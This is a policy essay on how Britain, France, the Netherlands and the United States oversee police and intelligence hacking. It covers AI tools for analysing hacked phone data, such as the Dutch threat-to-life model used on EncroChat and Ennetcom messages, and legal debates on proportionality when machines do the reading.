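Hacking may be somewhat easier to inspect than the handling of informants, because software can automatically log what it does. An inspector who can search those logs relies less on an officer's memory or candour. IPCO has started moving towards this kind of inspection, and carried out its first remote inspection of police records in early 2025. But the logs must be complete, and the agency or its supplier usually decides what the software records.

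### France: more hacking, scattered data

A French law of July 2015 created the Commission nationale de contrôle des techniques de renseignement (CNCTR). Before an intelligence service uses a surveillance technique, the CNCTR advises the prime minister, who decides whether to allow it. The CNCTR inspects the service afterwards. Since 2021, if the prime minister wants to go ahead against the CNCTR's advice, the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, must normally rule first.

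French law calls hacking of this kind "computer data collection". The CNCTR's *Annual Report* (2025) found that use of the technique had more than doubled in five years. Hessoun (2026), in *Renseignement français*, puts the increase in data-capture techniques at 136% over four years, or about 24% a year. At that pace, use doubles roughly every three years, so a commission whose staff did not grow would have to inspect each operation less thoroughly or inspect a smaller share of them.

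The CNCTR also regretted that its inspections kept finding irregularities despite the services' efforts. The services may be careless, the rules may be hard to follow, or the inspectors may be getting better at their work. In any of these cases, identifying irregularities was not enough to prevent new ones.

Oversight is difficult partly because the services have held the data from their own hacks, so inspectors have to look in several places and on systems that each service designed. The CNCTR asked for the data to go to a central body under the prime minister, the Groupement interministériel de contrôle. Intelligence Online's *Le gendarme des interceptions marque à la culotte le "hacking" des services* (2026) reported in July that this project was on schedule. It should make the data much easier to inspect, but it would also put a lot of very sensitive material in one place, where a single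 intruder might steal it.

Technical skill is a separate problem. Only one of the CNCTR's nine seats is reserved for a specialist in electronic communications; the others go to members of parliament and senior judges. In June 2026, Intelligence Online's *Surveillance des communications internationales* reported that the DGSE, France's foreign intelligence service, was equipping the commission with tools for overseeing international surveillance. The DGSE knows its own systems best, so this may be the quickest way to give inspectors working tools. But it also means that the DGSE supplies the tools used to inspect it. The CNCTR could reduce the risk by having outside engineers test them, for example by planting known violations in the data and checking whether the tools find them.

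### The Netherlands: from approval to supervision

The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence services between two bodies. The TIB reviews a minister's permission for a hack before the hack starts, and the hack cannot go ahead if the TIB finds the permission unlawful. The CTIVD supervises what the services do and has direct access to their systems. The services complained that this arrangement was too slow against state hacking groups, which may abandon one server and move to another within hours.

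A temporary act took effect in July 2024 and lasts four years. It applies to investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes aimed at the Netherlands or its interests. Once the TIB has approved an operation, the services do not always have to wait for new approval before adding other devices that the target uses. The act also moved the assessment of a hack's technical risks, such as damage to a server, from the TIB's prior review to the CTIVD's supervision during the operation. In return, the CTIVD received the power to order the services to stop and to delete data. The government can challenge the CTIVD's decisions before the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

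Suppose a foreign hacking group uses ten Dutch companies' servers in a month, one after another. If the services need a separate approval for each server, the group may have left before the approval arrives. With continuous supervision, the services can follow the group immediately, and the CTIVD can judge what they did instead of what they expected to do.

The companies lose some protection, however. If the CTIVD decides that hacking the seventh server was disproportionate, it can have the data deleted, but officers may already have read the company's files. If the overseer is short of staff, a hack can also continue while it awaits inspection, whereas a system of prior approval would delay the hack itself. The Dutch approach therefore depends on the CTIVD's ability to notice problems while there is still time to stop them.

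Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, resigned in 2022 in protest at the planned law, which would also remove the technical risk assessment from the TIB's work. Supporters of the law could answer that engineers are more useful watching a live operation than only reading a plan for it. Both arguments have some force. Having technical staff at each stage would offer the best protection, although a small country may struggle to find enough of them with security clearance.

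### The United States: committees and an emptied board

Two committees of Congress, one in the Senate and one in the House of Representatives, are the main outside overseers of intelligence in the United States. By law, the executive must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. They can demand documents, question officials under oath and recommend cutting a programme's budget. They do not approve individual hacks, and they cannot order an agency to delete somebody's messages. ICE is not part of the intelligence community, so other committees and individual members of Congress handle most questions about its spyware.

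Access to records can be contentious. When Senate staff investigated the CIA's detention programme, they read its files on computers that the CIA had set up in a CIA building. In 2014, the agency's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly gained access to the part of the system reserved for the Senate. The committee still published a long and damaging summary that December. It had enough access and political weight to finish its work, but the CIA's control of the computers had left the investigators exposed to the agency.

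The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a smaller, specialist body within the executive branch. It has five members when full. They can examine classified records and interview officials about counter-terrorism programmes, but they cannot stop a programme. The board's remit excludes ordinary criminal investigations and most spying on foreign governments.

Even so, the board may be influential although it can only advise. In 2014 it examined the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records and reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Congress ended that form of collection the next year. The board does not deserve all the credit, because leaks by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had already made the programme a political issue. But the board could read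 the secret evidence behind the NSA's claims, while journalists and most members of Congress could not.

In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. One seat was already vacant, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained, and the board needs three members for a quorum. Without a quorum, it could not issue reports as a board or open new investigations, though its staff could continue some existing work. The board also lost much of its members' technical knowledge, because one of those removed was Edward Felten, a computer scientist.

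Two of the dismissed members sued. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but an appeals court soon suspended the ruling. Williams's term ended in January 2026, and the law allows a member to stay for at most a year after that. Without new appointments, by February 2027 the board would still have the legal right to see classified records but no members to exercise it.

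Ministers could also weaken British oversight through IPCO's budget, which they set. IPCO has warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. Such cuts would probably attract less attention than dismissing the commissioner.

### Secret agencies using opaque systems

So far, the difficulty has mostly been getting access to information that somebody in the agency understands. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who has worked as a White House national security lawyer, describes a harder problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The argument runs roughly as follows:

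1. National security agencies work in secret, so the public cannot judge most of what they do.
2. Democracies therefore rely on a small number of people with access, such as agency lawyers, inspectors, judges and legislators, to ask for reasons and check that the agencies act lawfully and competently.
3. Some AI systems reach their results in ways that even their developers cannot fully explain.
4. When an agency relies on such a system, the people with access may be unable to get an adequate explanation either.
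5. Oversight therefore becomes weaker in an area where the public cannot make up for it.

The first premise is largely true, though leaks and court cases are exceptions that usually come late. The second premise is also a fair description of the British, French, Dutch and American systems. A critic might call it too favorable, because small groups of insiders sometimes become too close to the agencies. If so, the problem is older than AI and probably worse than Deeks's argument requires.

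The claim that opaque software weakens oversight is less well supported. An inspector can find out how often a system is wrong without knowing how every part of it works. Courts accept evidence from trained dogs on much the same basis. Human officers can be opaque too, and the reasons they give may not be the real ones, as the Agent X case suggests. An inspector can also rerun software on the same data with one detail changed, which is impossible with an officer's past decision.

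But this reply works only if the agency has kept the data and the exact version of the software, and lets inspectors experiment with them. A commercial supplier may refuse this, or may update the system every few weeks. The inspectors also need the skill to design a fair test. Deeks's argument is therefore strongest as a warning about bodies that can read files but cannot test systems. A panel of six people working 20 days a year would struggle to do that testing for every agency in Britain.

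Deeks proposes that Congress handle the riskiest national security uses of AI somewhat as it handles covert action, which needs the president's approval and a report to the intelligence committees. This would make a particular person responsible and ensure that the committees know the system exists, but it would not by itself help them understand the system.

### Whether procedure has replaced limits

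Even a body with all three powers can enforce only the rules it has. *National Security as Exception* (Duroy and Scheinin, 2026) argues that the European Court of Human Rights has allowed those rules to become mostly procedural. The court interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 8 protects private life. A state may limit this right only if the measure is lawful, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. On the traditional view, national security is one such aim, and the court must still decide whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate to it.

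Duroy and Scheinin contend that the European Court of Human Rights has effectively stopped questioning whether states may conduct mass surveillance. Their main examples are two 2021 judgments on the bulk interception of communications in Britain and Sweden. The court concentrated on safeguards, such as independent approval and later review, and accepted that states could run such programmes if the safeguards were good enough. Duroy and Scheinin think this made national security a de facto exception to the right to privacy, and that the judgments showed governments how to make surveillance look compliant.

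This criticism concerns bulk interception. Duroy and Scheinin describe the court's decisions on surveillance of known suspects as relatively protective, and most police hacking is closer to that kind of surveillance. Their criticism applies better to bulk equipment interference, or to hacks that reach every user of a service, such as the EncroChat hack.

Procedure makes violations discoverable. MI5 could find the cameras it had left running because each authorisation had a recorded end date. Without such records, nobody could check whether a ban on excessive surveillance was being followed. Courts also give procedure some weight. In the 2021 British case, the judges found a violation of Article 8 partly because no independent body had approved the bulk warrants.

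However, inspectors can only find breaches of existing procedure, and the government may respond to a breach by removing the rule. A code of practice told agencies not to invite phone and internet companies to hand over communications data voluntarily by relying on certain exemptions in data protection law. In a dispute with the intelligence agencies, IPCO concluded that MI5 and GCHQ had failed to take account of this rule, but it also accepted that following the rule strictly would be unworkable. The government removed it from the new code in June 2025. The rule may have been a bad one, but its removal meant that the same conduct no longer breached the code.

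Duroy and Scheinin see an alternative in *Podchasov v. Russia*, a 2024 judgment about Russia's demand for access to encrypted messages on Telegram. They read it as recognising a core of privacy that a state may not violate even for national security, but they worry that it could remain an isolated judgment against a country that other governments already regard as an offender.

Britain's order to Apple illustrates the disagreement. IPCO objects to calling such orders a "backdoor", because an agency would still need separate authorisation, under IPCO's oversight, before it obtained anyone's data. That requirement is a good safeguard against British police reading messages without permission, but it doesn't protect users from criminals or foreign states, who could exploit the same weakness without authorisation. To protect users from them, the law would have to forbid such orders. An inspector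 could check compliance with that ban more easily than the proportionality of thousands of separate warrants.

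## How AI is used to analyse hacked data

In spring 2020, French investigators hacked the EncroChat phone network and collected far more messages than detectives could read. Police in several countries used automated analytics, the algorithmic analysis of data already collected, to decide which messages to read first. An inspector checking this work has to examine the software as well as officers' decisions. Lawyers still dispute whether it is legal to keep and analyse the data, and Solomon, a Greek investigative outlet, reports that a related case has reached the EU's Court of Justice.

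### From the phone to the case file

The process starts with extraction, in which software copies each message from a suspect's phone along with its time, its sender and the app it came from. *Data-Driven Investigations in a Cross-Border Setting*, an article by Dutch practitioners, stresses the importance of keeping an unedited copy. If a message has the wrong time, analysts may correct it in their working copy, but the correction and the reason for it should stay visible so that a court can compare the two versions.

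Indexing software then recovers deleted files, unpacks archives and builds an index, so that a search for "sleep" finds every message containing the word. It may also turn speech or handwriting into searchable text. Mistakes at this stage are easy to overlook. If the software misreads a name in a handwritten note, a search for that name will not find the note.

Next, a model classifies the messages or ranks them by how suspicious they are. An officer reads the messages the model has flagged, ideally with the surrounding conversation, and decides whether a word such as "sleep" refers to murder or to going to bed. Police may then warn the potential victim, arrest someone or use the message as evidence.

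The start and end of this process usually leave the best records, because police have the original copy and a prosecution produces a case file. Records of the middle depend on how engineers set up the system. It can save each message's score, the version of the model and the officer's verdict on each flagged message. But the model scores nearly all messages too low for anyone to read them, so there is no human verdict on those messages to save.

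### The threat-to-life model

The Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), part of the Dutch justice ministry, built one of the best-documented models of this kind. Computer Weekly's *Dutch police used deep learning model to predict threats to life* reports that the NFI built software in late 2019 to find messages about drugs, then adapted it to find threats to life. The new model was ready when EncroChat messages began to arrive on 1 April 2020. The hack yielded at least 25 million messages, though published totals range from about 20 million to 70 million.

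The NFI first trained the model on web pages and newspaper articles to give it a general grasp of language, then on suspected criminals' messages. It also drew up a list of signal words that could indicate planned violence, such as "sleep", "dolls" and "disappear". Police officers labelled sentences containing these words as threatening or harmless, and the NFI trained the model on tens of thousands of these sentences. Europol, the EU's police agency, helped to make similar lists in French and English, according to the Dutch trade publication Security Management.

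The model gives each message a score between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning that a threat is more likely. Den Bruinen and Coumans (2025), in *Landschap schets*, a collection of Dutch case studies, emphasise that police used it to monitor new messages in nearly real time rather than to search a finished archive. By July 2020, Dutch investigators had warned 22 people that they were in danger. *Threat to Life* (2023), a EuroPython talk by the model's developers, put the number of potential victims warned at "dozens".

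*Threat To Life model*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, listed the model as in use in December 2025. The entry says the model is meant to help specialist police teams prevent murders, kidnappings and serious assaults. As safeguards, it says that people check the scores and decide whether to intervene, and that the police and the NFI keep the data clean and update the model as criminals' slang changes. It also acknowledges that the model can miss threats and raise false alarms.

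The entry does not show how often either happens, or how high a score must be before an officer sees the message. Its impact assessment field is empty, which could mean that nobody did one or only that nobody filled in the form. For a tool that searches cold-case files, the register lists a data protection assessment and a quick ethics scan.

The register also puts the threat-to-life model under "other algorithms", but it classes a model that helps officials choose which wage-subsidy applications to investigate as "impactful". A person makes the final decision about a threat, but this does not easily justify the difference, because officials also review the subsidy applications themselves. Other police models may be missing from the register, which does not yet include every algorithm, according to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Algorithm Register NFI*.

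The NFI improves the model by training it on checked results. This should reduce false alarms, but it is less useful for finding threats the model misses. If officers check only flagged messages, they will rarely see, and so rarely label, a threat in slang that the model does not recognise. Den Bruinen and Coumans add that the model remains partly opaque, a risk its users try to manage with documentation, software that helps explain its results, and legal review.

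### How many flags are real

Even a model with a low error rate can produce far more false alarms than real finds when real threats are rare. The figures below are invented, because the register gives no error rates. Suppose 2,500 of 25 million messages (one in 10,000) are real threats, and a model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other messages. Suppose also that officers take 30 seconds to read each message.

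| | No model | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.01% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages officers read | 25,000,000 | about 252,000 | about 4,750 |
| Real threats among them | 2,500 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Share that are real threats | 0.01% | 0.9% | 47% |
| Reading time | about 208,000 hours | about 2,100 hours | about 40 hours |

At the 1% rate, the model produces about 250,000 false alarms, or 111 for every real threat it finds. It is still very useful, because fifty officers working 40 hours a week could read everything it flags in just over a week, whereas reading every message would take them about two years. But a week may be too long if a gang plans to kill somebody tomorrow, so officers would need to start with the messages that have the highest scores. At the 0.01% rate, one officer could read every flagged message in a week, and nearly half of them would be real threats.

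Police could reduce false alarms by raising the score at which a message reaches an officer, but they would then miss more real threats. The example assumes that police catch 90% of real threats in both cases, which in practice would require a better model.

Missed threats are much harder to count than false alarms. An inspector can estimate the false alarms by reading a few hundred flagged messages. But the 250 missed threats are scattered among nearly 25 million unflagged messages, about one in 99,000. An inspector who read 10,000 unflagged messages at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding even one missed threat. The inspector would learn more by reading messages that scored just below the cut-off, or by adding known threats to the data and seeing how many the model catches.

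A false alarm in this system means that an officer reads a message unnecessarily, which is a much smaller harm than a wrongful arrest. It is still collateral intrusion when the message comes from someone nobody suspects, and at the 1% rate officers would read about 250,000 messages that contain no threat. (Whether the software's own reading of the other messages is also an intrusion is a separate question.)

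### Britain's cloud system

Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) analysed EncroChat data with ready-made Amazon software, not the Dutch model. Computer Weekly's *How the UK crime agency repurposed Amazon cloud platform to analyse EncroChat* reports that the NCA added this software to its existing cloud platform, including machine learning that extracted text and handwriting from messages and photographs. An NCA spokesperson said that adding the software took hours, while building the same capability from scratch might have taken more than a month. The platform grew from tens of users to 300 within two weeks.

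Europol supplied the NCA with overnight downloads of data from phones in the UK, and NCA investigators used keyword searches to find threats as messages arrived. The NCA processed the data and sent it as spreadsheets to regional crime units, police forces, the Border Force, the Prison Service and the tax authority, which searched it again. An inspector might therefore need records from the French police, Europol, the NCA and a local force to reconstruct how one message became evidence.

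By July 2020, the NCA said that it and other police forces had prevented 200 threats to life. That is nine times the number of people the Dutch police had warned by then, but the two counts measure different things, so they are weak evidence of which system was better. They do suggest that police could find many threats without a specialised model. The best way to measure what the Dutch model adds would be to run it and a keyword search on the same messages and have officers check both sets of results.

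### Europol's missing records

Europol also kept a copy of the EncroChat data and planned to train seven machine-learning models to run once over all of it, so that its analysts would have fewer messages to check. Europol argued that this was not a new type of processing with specific risks. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for EU bodies, disagreed. Its formal opinion (EDPS, 2022) called using such models to identify and prioritise data a "substantial change to the manner of processing", so Europol had to consult the EDPS beforehand.

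Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*, an investigation based on internal documents, reports that EDPS inspectors who visited Europol in September 2021 found almost no records of how it had monitored its models during training. Europol had written all the documents it supplied on the models' development after that work stopped, and it had not considered the risks of bias or statistical inaccuracy. It had issued a policy, *Development and Use of Machine Learning Tools* (2021), three months before the visit, but this could not make up for the missing records.

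Europol never used the seven models in an investigation, so the missing records did not affect any suspect. If it had, a defence lawyer might have had no reliable account of how the models selected a client's messages.

### Language models that answer questions

The Dutch model attaches a score to an existing message. A large language model can instead write an answer to a question, such as whether two suspects met in March. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, lists as an advantage that investigators can refine their questions as they search large collections of chats and emails. However, the model may describe a meeting that appears nowhere in the data. *Scout* (2025), a paper on finding evidence with language models, cites early research on ChatGPT in warning that such errors are common and that people must check the output. Current models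 are much more capable, but an officer still needs a way to check each answer.

Cellebrite (2026), which makes phone-extraction tools, says that its Genesis system solves this problem by linking every answer to the item of data it came from. It also says that Genesis uses only the evidence investigators upload and searches only what the warrant permits. These are the seller's own claims, but if the warrant limit works, it would be an improvement on British warrants, which need not state how officers will search the data.

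The links would help officers catch invented answers, but they are less useful for finding omissions. If Genesis reports that two suspects met in March and links to a message arranging the meeting, an officer can confirm that the message exists. The link does not show whether Genesis overlooked a later message cancelling the meeting.

Other police tools are being built or tested. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that tools under development with Palantir, an American data-analysis company, will let British investigators use AI on data from mobile phones. In the Netherlands, the NFI is a partner in GPT-NL, a Dutch language model whose developers planned to test it on the NFI's tasks in late 2025. Dutch police have also used cold cases to test a search tool that can find "cord" when an officer types "rope".

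British police have been more cautious about using AI to write evidence. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reported in June that forces in England and Wales had paused its use in court statements. Thorne's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) attributes the pause to concerns about the accuracy and provenance of material from commercial systems. The pause covers only some uses of generative AI, so tools that search phones may not be affected.

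Israel's army appears to have gone furthest in applying language models to private conversations, though the data comes mainly from interception rather than hacking. An officer told Fortune (2025) that the army uses Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate calls, texts and audio messages collected through mass surveillance. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, smaller language models already help the army identify Palestinians in the West Bank who express anger at the occupation. The army's intelligence unit 8200 was training a large model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, some of them from intercepted conversations. In March 2025 it was unclear whether the army had started to use this model.

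Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the most pressing problem in the West Bank was less the models' accuracy than that they helped the army arrest many more people, often on vague suspicion. One source said that a commander sometimes just wanted 100 arrests a month. The army replied that professionals lead a rigorous process to ensure accuracy. If the sources are right, a final human decision is a weak safeguard when the person making it wants more names. In the Dutch system, by contrast, a flag typically leads to a warning for a potential victim, so officers have less reason to accept doubtful flags.

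### Ennetcom and the messages nobody read

Software that selects what police read also influences what a court sees. Dutch courts faced this issue before the threat-to-life model existed, in a case about Ennetcom, which supplied encrypted BlackBerry phones. In 2016, police seized and copied its servers, which held 3.6 million encrypted messages. In spring 2018, a Dutch court sentenced Naoufal F. to 18 years in prison, largely because decrypted messages indicated that he had ordered a murder.

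*Dutch Police Fight Crime by Cracking PGP Phones*, in Communications of the ACM, explains how police found the evidence using Hansken, the NFI's search engine for seized data. They first selected the messages in Dutch, then looked for conversations containing nicknames or suspected code words, such as "fruit" for drugs and "put to sleep" for killing. After the first search they expanded the list to more than 100 terms and searched twice more, without anyone ever reading the whole collection.

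The defence questioned how the data had entered Hansken, whether anyone had edited it, and how accurate the system was. The court ruled that prosecutors had obtained and searched the messages lawfully. The Netherlands Forensic Institute welcomed the ruling as a vote of confidence and described Hansken as merely a tool, with no influence on the information found. This is true in that a search does not alter a message, but the choice of search terms determines which messages police find, and a list of code words for murder and drugs is bound to favour incriminating ones.

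A court might therefore see genuine messages that give a false picture of the full exchange. If a suspect writes "put him to sleep" and adds "only kidding" an hour later, a keyword search may find the first message and miss the second. The suspect may remember the joke, but pointing it out would mean admitting they wrote the threat.

David Graus, an independent data scientist who examined the search for the case, thought the method of selecting conversations was crude. He also criticised the lack of documentation for Hansken, which had a new version every three weeks on average. Frequent updates are reasonable when phones keep changing, but unless police keep the old versions, an expert may not be able to reproduce a search.

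A Canadian court also imposed an unusual safeguard in the case by allowing the Netherlands to use the data only if prosecutors told a court in advance what they intended to examine. Once prosecutors had approval, Hansken separated that subset from the rest for investigators. This gave a judge control over searches of data the police already had, but evidence in the defendant's favour could lie outside the approved subset.

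Dutch defence lawyers can now search some of this material themselves from their own offices. They once had to travel to the Netherlands Forensic Institute and work under supervision, but the institute's *Launch of new Hansken facility* describes a secure connection that lets them use Hansken remotely, once they have permission. The system does not record their searches, so the police and prosecutors cannot see what they looked for. A lawyer can check privately whether the "only kidding" message exists before the client decides whether to admit writing the threat.

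This access is much less useful for testing whether the prosecution's selection was fair. Lawyers can view the messages but cannot save, print or copy them, so they cannot give the data to an expert to analyse with other software. They also usually see only a selection relevant to their own case. If two other users discussed who really ordered the murder, the selection might not include their conversation. Some Dutch courts have let the defence read other people's messages or have the entire collection searched for keywords. But in a case about Sky ECC, another hacked phone network, a court refused to tell the defence which other contacts police had identified.

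Access was also limited. The NFI expected lawyers to use the remote system in about 100 cases that year, when Hansken was already in use in thousands, and it described the system as a provisional three-year arrangement. In a case about EncroChat, the EU's Court of Justice has since ruled that courts must exclude evidence if the accused cannot comment on it effectively. National courts still have to decide what that requires when software has selected the evidence. At a minimum, the defence would need the search terms or model version that police used, and an independent expert would need to be able to run a different search on the full collection under supervision.

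## Proportionality when a machine does the reading

A judge who approves a hack must decide in advance whether it is proportionate, usually without knowing whether an officer or a model will read the data. Lawyers disagree about how much it matters which of them does. If machine reading intrudes on privacy, warrants may now permit much more intrusion than they did when officers had to do all the reading, but if it doesn't, AI could make hacking less intrusive.

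### The four questions

British courts take their test from *Bank Mellat*, a 2013 Supreme Court case about financial restrictions on an Iranian bank. When the state interferes with a right such as privacy, a judge asks four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
3. Could the state have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
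4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the interests of the community?

Suppose police want to hack the phone of a man they suspect of arranging cocaine deliveries. The phone holds 40,000 messages that he exchanged with 300 people over five years. Stopping drug trafficking is clearly an important aim. The hack is rationally connected to that aim if, for example, an informant says the man arranges deliveries by text, but probably not if he only does business in person.

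On the third question, police might get the same evidence by watching the garage where he meets buyers. If that wouldn't work, they could limit the hack to one app and the last three months. The fair-balance question then applies to the intrusion that remains. The phone may contain messages to the man's doctor and his sister's account of her divorce. A judge might accept that intrusion to catch a major importer, but not to catch someone who sells to a few friends.

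Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, found that practitioners use "necessity" sometimes for the first question and sometimes for the third. An applicant could therefore prove an urgent need to stop trafficking but forget to look for a less intrusive method. They also cite an argument that the third question protects rights better than the fourth, because comparing measures makes people more aware of the alternatives and so less likely to accept an unjustified intrusion. AI could change the answer to the third question in particular, since filtering messages with a model may be less intrusive than having an officer read them all.

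### The argument from scarce attention

The main argument that AI makes existing warrants more intrusive goes roughly as follows:

1. A shortage of human attention used to limit how much of the collected data anybody read.
2. The people who authorised hacks weighed the intrusion on that basis.
3. AI removes the shortage.
4. So a warrant with the same wording now permits more intrusion.

A model could read every message on the suspected dealer's phone in minutes. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Few police forces would spend that long on a minor case, so without a model most of the sister's messages would remain unread.

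The first premise resembles a point Justice Samuel Alito made in *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 US Supreme Court case about the government tracking a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Before computers, Alito wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following someone for four weeks took so many agents that only an unusually important investigation could justify it.

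Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated how much cheaper it had become to track a suspect. Secretly following a suspect with five cars cost about $275 an hour, mostly in agents' pay. A radio beeper reduced this to about $105, because two agents still had to follow by car. A GPS device used for 28 days cost $0.36 an hour. The total for those 28 days fell from $184,800 with five cars to $240 with GPS, a factor of 770.

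Bankston and Soltani proposed that a technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper. They admitted that the tenfold line was somewhat arbitrary. Their proposal draws on Orin Kerr, an American law professor, who argues that courts tighten the rules when technology gives the police much more power.

Their figures support the first premise only by analogy, because they cover the cost of collecting location data but not of reviewing it. The cost of reading can be roughly calculated from their estimate of $50 an hour for an FBI agent. In the earlier invented example, reading all 25 million messages would take 208,000 hours and cost about $10.4 million. Reading only the messages flagged by a model with a 1% false-alarm rate would cost about $105,000, plus computing. This is about a hundredfold reduction, well past the tenfold line.

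The time officers needed to read messages never fully limited police searches. Dutch police searched the 3.6 million Ennetcom messages by keyword without reading most of them. But keywords find only what officers think to look for, while an officer can ask a language model to find anything suspicious. This limit also mainly protected suspects in minor cases and the people who wrote to them, because police would always have found eight weeks to read a murder suspect's phone.

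There is less evidence for the second premise. Commissioners do not publish their reasons for approving individual hacks, so it is hard to know how much reading they expect. One government lawyer told Janjeva and colleagues that intrusion on a specific person needs a stronger justification than bulk data, which analysts may not review in the same detail or at all. At least this lawyer, then, saw the lack of human attention as a reason to worry less. Janjeva and colleagues also noted that agencies may have designed their rules for handling data on the assumption that people would read it.

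The *Proportionality Guidelines* (2022) of Britain's Technology Advisory Panel list whether a human or a machine inspects the data among the factors that usually carry more weight. One consideration is whether people could inspect the entire data set without a machine.

A careful commissioner might nevertheless assume that police will read every message on a suspect's phone, in which case AI would add little to what the commissioner had already accepted. The second premise is therefore more convincing for a mass hack like EncroChat than for a hack of one person's phone.

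As for the third premise, AI has reduced the shortage of attention but not ended it. Officers still have to check what a model flags, and a model that raises many false alarms can flag more than they can read. The model itself has no such limit. Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, has warned that AI could let investigations cover far more people than was possible before, according to Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*. Agencies may also ask to collect more data once they can analyse all of it.

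Even if every premise is true, the argument does not show that these hacks have become disproportionate. A model that reads everything is also more likely to find the message that proves the case or saves a life. The benefit and the intrusion both increase, so a judge would have to weigh them again. The argument also depends on machine reading being an intrusion, which some people deny.

### When no person reads the message

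One objection is that the intrusion happens when data is collected, no matter who reads it later. Marion Oswald, who co-wrote the 2023 study, has said that collecting data without consent is always intrusive, even if software does the analysis and nobody sees the result. If collection were the whole intrusion, the scarce-attention argument would fail, because a warrant to copy the phone would already have permitted all of it.

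Collection is intrusive, but it seems clear that what is done with the data afterwards can make the intrusion worse. Suppose two police forces copy the same phone. One deletes its copy unopened when the suspect confesses, and the other spends a month building a profile of the suspect's marriage. Few people would regard these as equally intrusive. Janjeva and colleagues quote a broader version of the objection from earlier research, in which collection, storage and processing are all intrusive and it makes no difference whether a person or an algorithm does the processing. But this version supports the scarce-attention argument, because it implies that more processing by a model is more intrusion.

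Others think that machine sorting protects innocent people by keeping humans from reading their messages. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024), an American law review article, argues that such filtered searches avoid many of the traditional problems of mass surveillance and will weaken most privacy-based objections under the US Constitution. One government lawyer in the British study accepted that machine selection invades privacy, but thought it important that no human is aware of the data at first. A police lawyer was less sure, saying that a computer should do only what a human would be allowed to do, but that it might do those tasks less intrusively.

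Whether sorting messages with a model protects privacy depends on what officers would otherwise have read. Suppose an officer has one 40-hour week to search the suspected dealer's phone and can read 4,800 of its 40,000 messages in that time. If a model flags 500 messages and the officer reads only those, people see 4,300 fewer messages, but the model also examines 35,200 that nobody would otherwise have looked at. The sister is probably better off if her account of her divorce was among the first 4,800. Otherwise she gains nothing, and the model has examined a message that nobody would have seen.

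In *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (2025), Powell, Oswald and Janjeva found that people did not see automated processing as inherently less intrusive, and cared as much about accuracy and fairness as about privacy. They used a poll of 3,554 UK adults and a citizens' panel of 33 people. Support for national security data processing was strong overall but significantly lower among young and vulnerable adults.

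Savanta's *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025) describes a poll of a representative sample of 3,035 adults and a separate sample of 519 people aged 18 to 24, both interviewed online in late 2024. Computer Weekly reports that 61% of respondents said they understood the agencies' work only slightly or not at all. The poll is useful evidence of what people expect, but it doesn't show whether they are right about machines.

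### Bridges and the problem of adding up

The most relevant British ruling on machine intrusion concerns facial recognition. In 2017 and 2018, South Wales Police used cameras and software to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The software almost immediately discarded faces that did not match. A man named Bridges, who was not on the list, challenged its use on a shopping street and at an arena.

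The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) held that the police had acted unlawfully, partly because their rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. But Bridges lost on proportionality. His lawyer argued that the court should count the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges replied that the effect on each person was as negligible as the effect on Bridges, and that weighing it was "not a question of simple multiplication".

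Police lawyers should be careful about relying on this passage to justify using AI on hacked data. The court did not need to decide the point, because it had already found the interference unlawful on another ground. The judges also stressed that Bridges was challenging two particular uses of the cameras and complaining only of their effect on him. They accepted that it may be right to consider everybody affected by a general measure such as a policy. A challenge to a national policy of running a model over every hacked phone could therefore end differently.

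The facts were also much more favourable to the police than in a typical hack. The cameras were in public, the police had announced their use, and no officer could see the personal information of anyone who did not match. Hacking is secret, and the data can include years of private conversations that police keep after the model has finished reading them.

*Automatic facial recognition and the intensification of police surveillance* (Keenan, 2021) criticised the ruling. As Janjeva and colleagues summarise the objection, the court overlooked how automated systems put whole groups under surveillance, so intrusions that seem negligible for each person may become disproportionate in total. They note that the Investigatory Powers Act already gives special treatment to large sets of personal data that mostly concern people of no interest to the agencies, which is hard to reconcile with assessing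 the intrusion on only one person at a time.

The court's position has some merit. If judges added up small intrusions, a large enough number of scanned messages would outweigh a murder victim's life. One police lawyer in the 2023 study made much the same point. But under the fair-balance question, judges weigh the individual's loss against the interests of the whole community. If they count the benefit to millions of people and the harm to only one, the state starts with a large advantage. Judges would do better to treat the number of people affected as relevant without trying to multiply it by an exact amount of harm.

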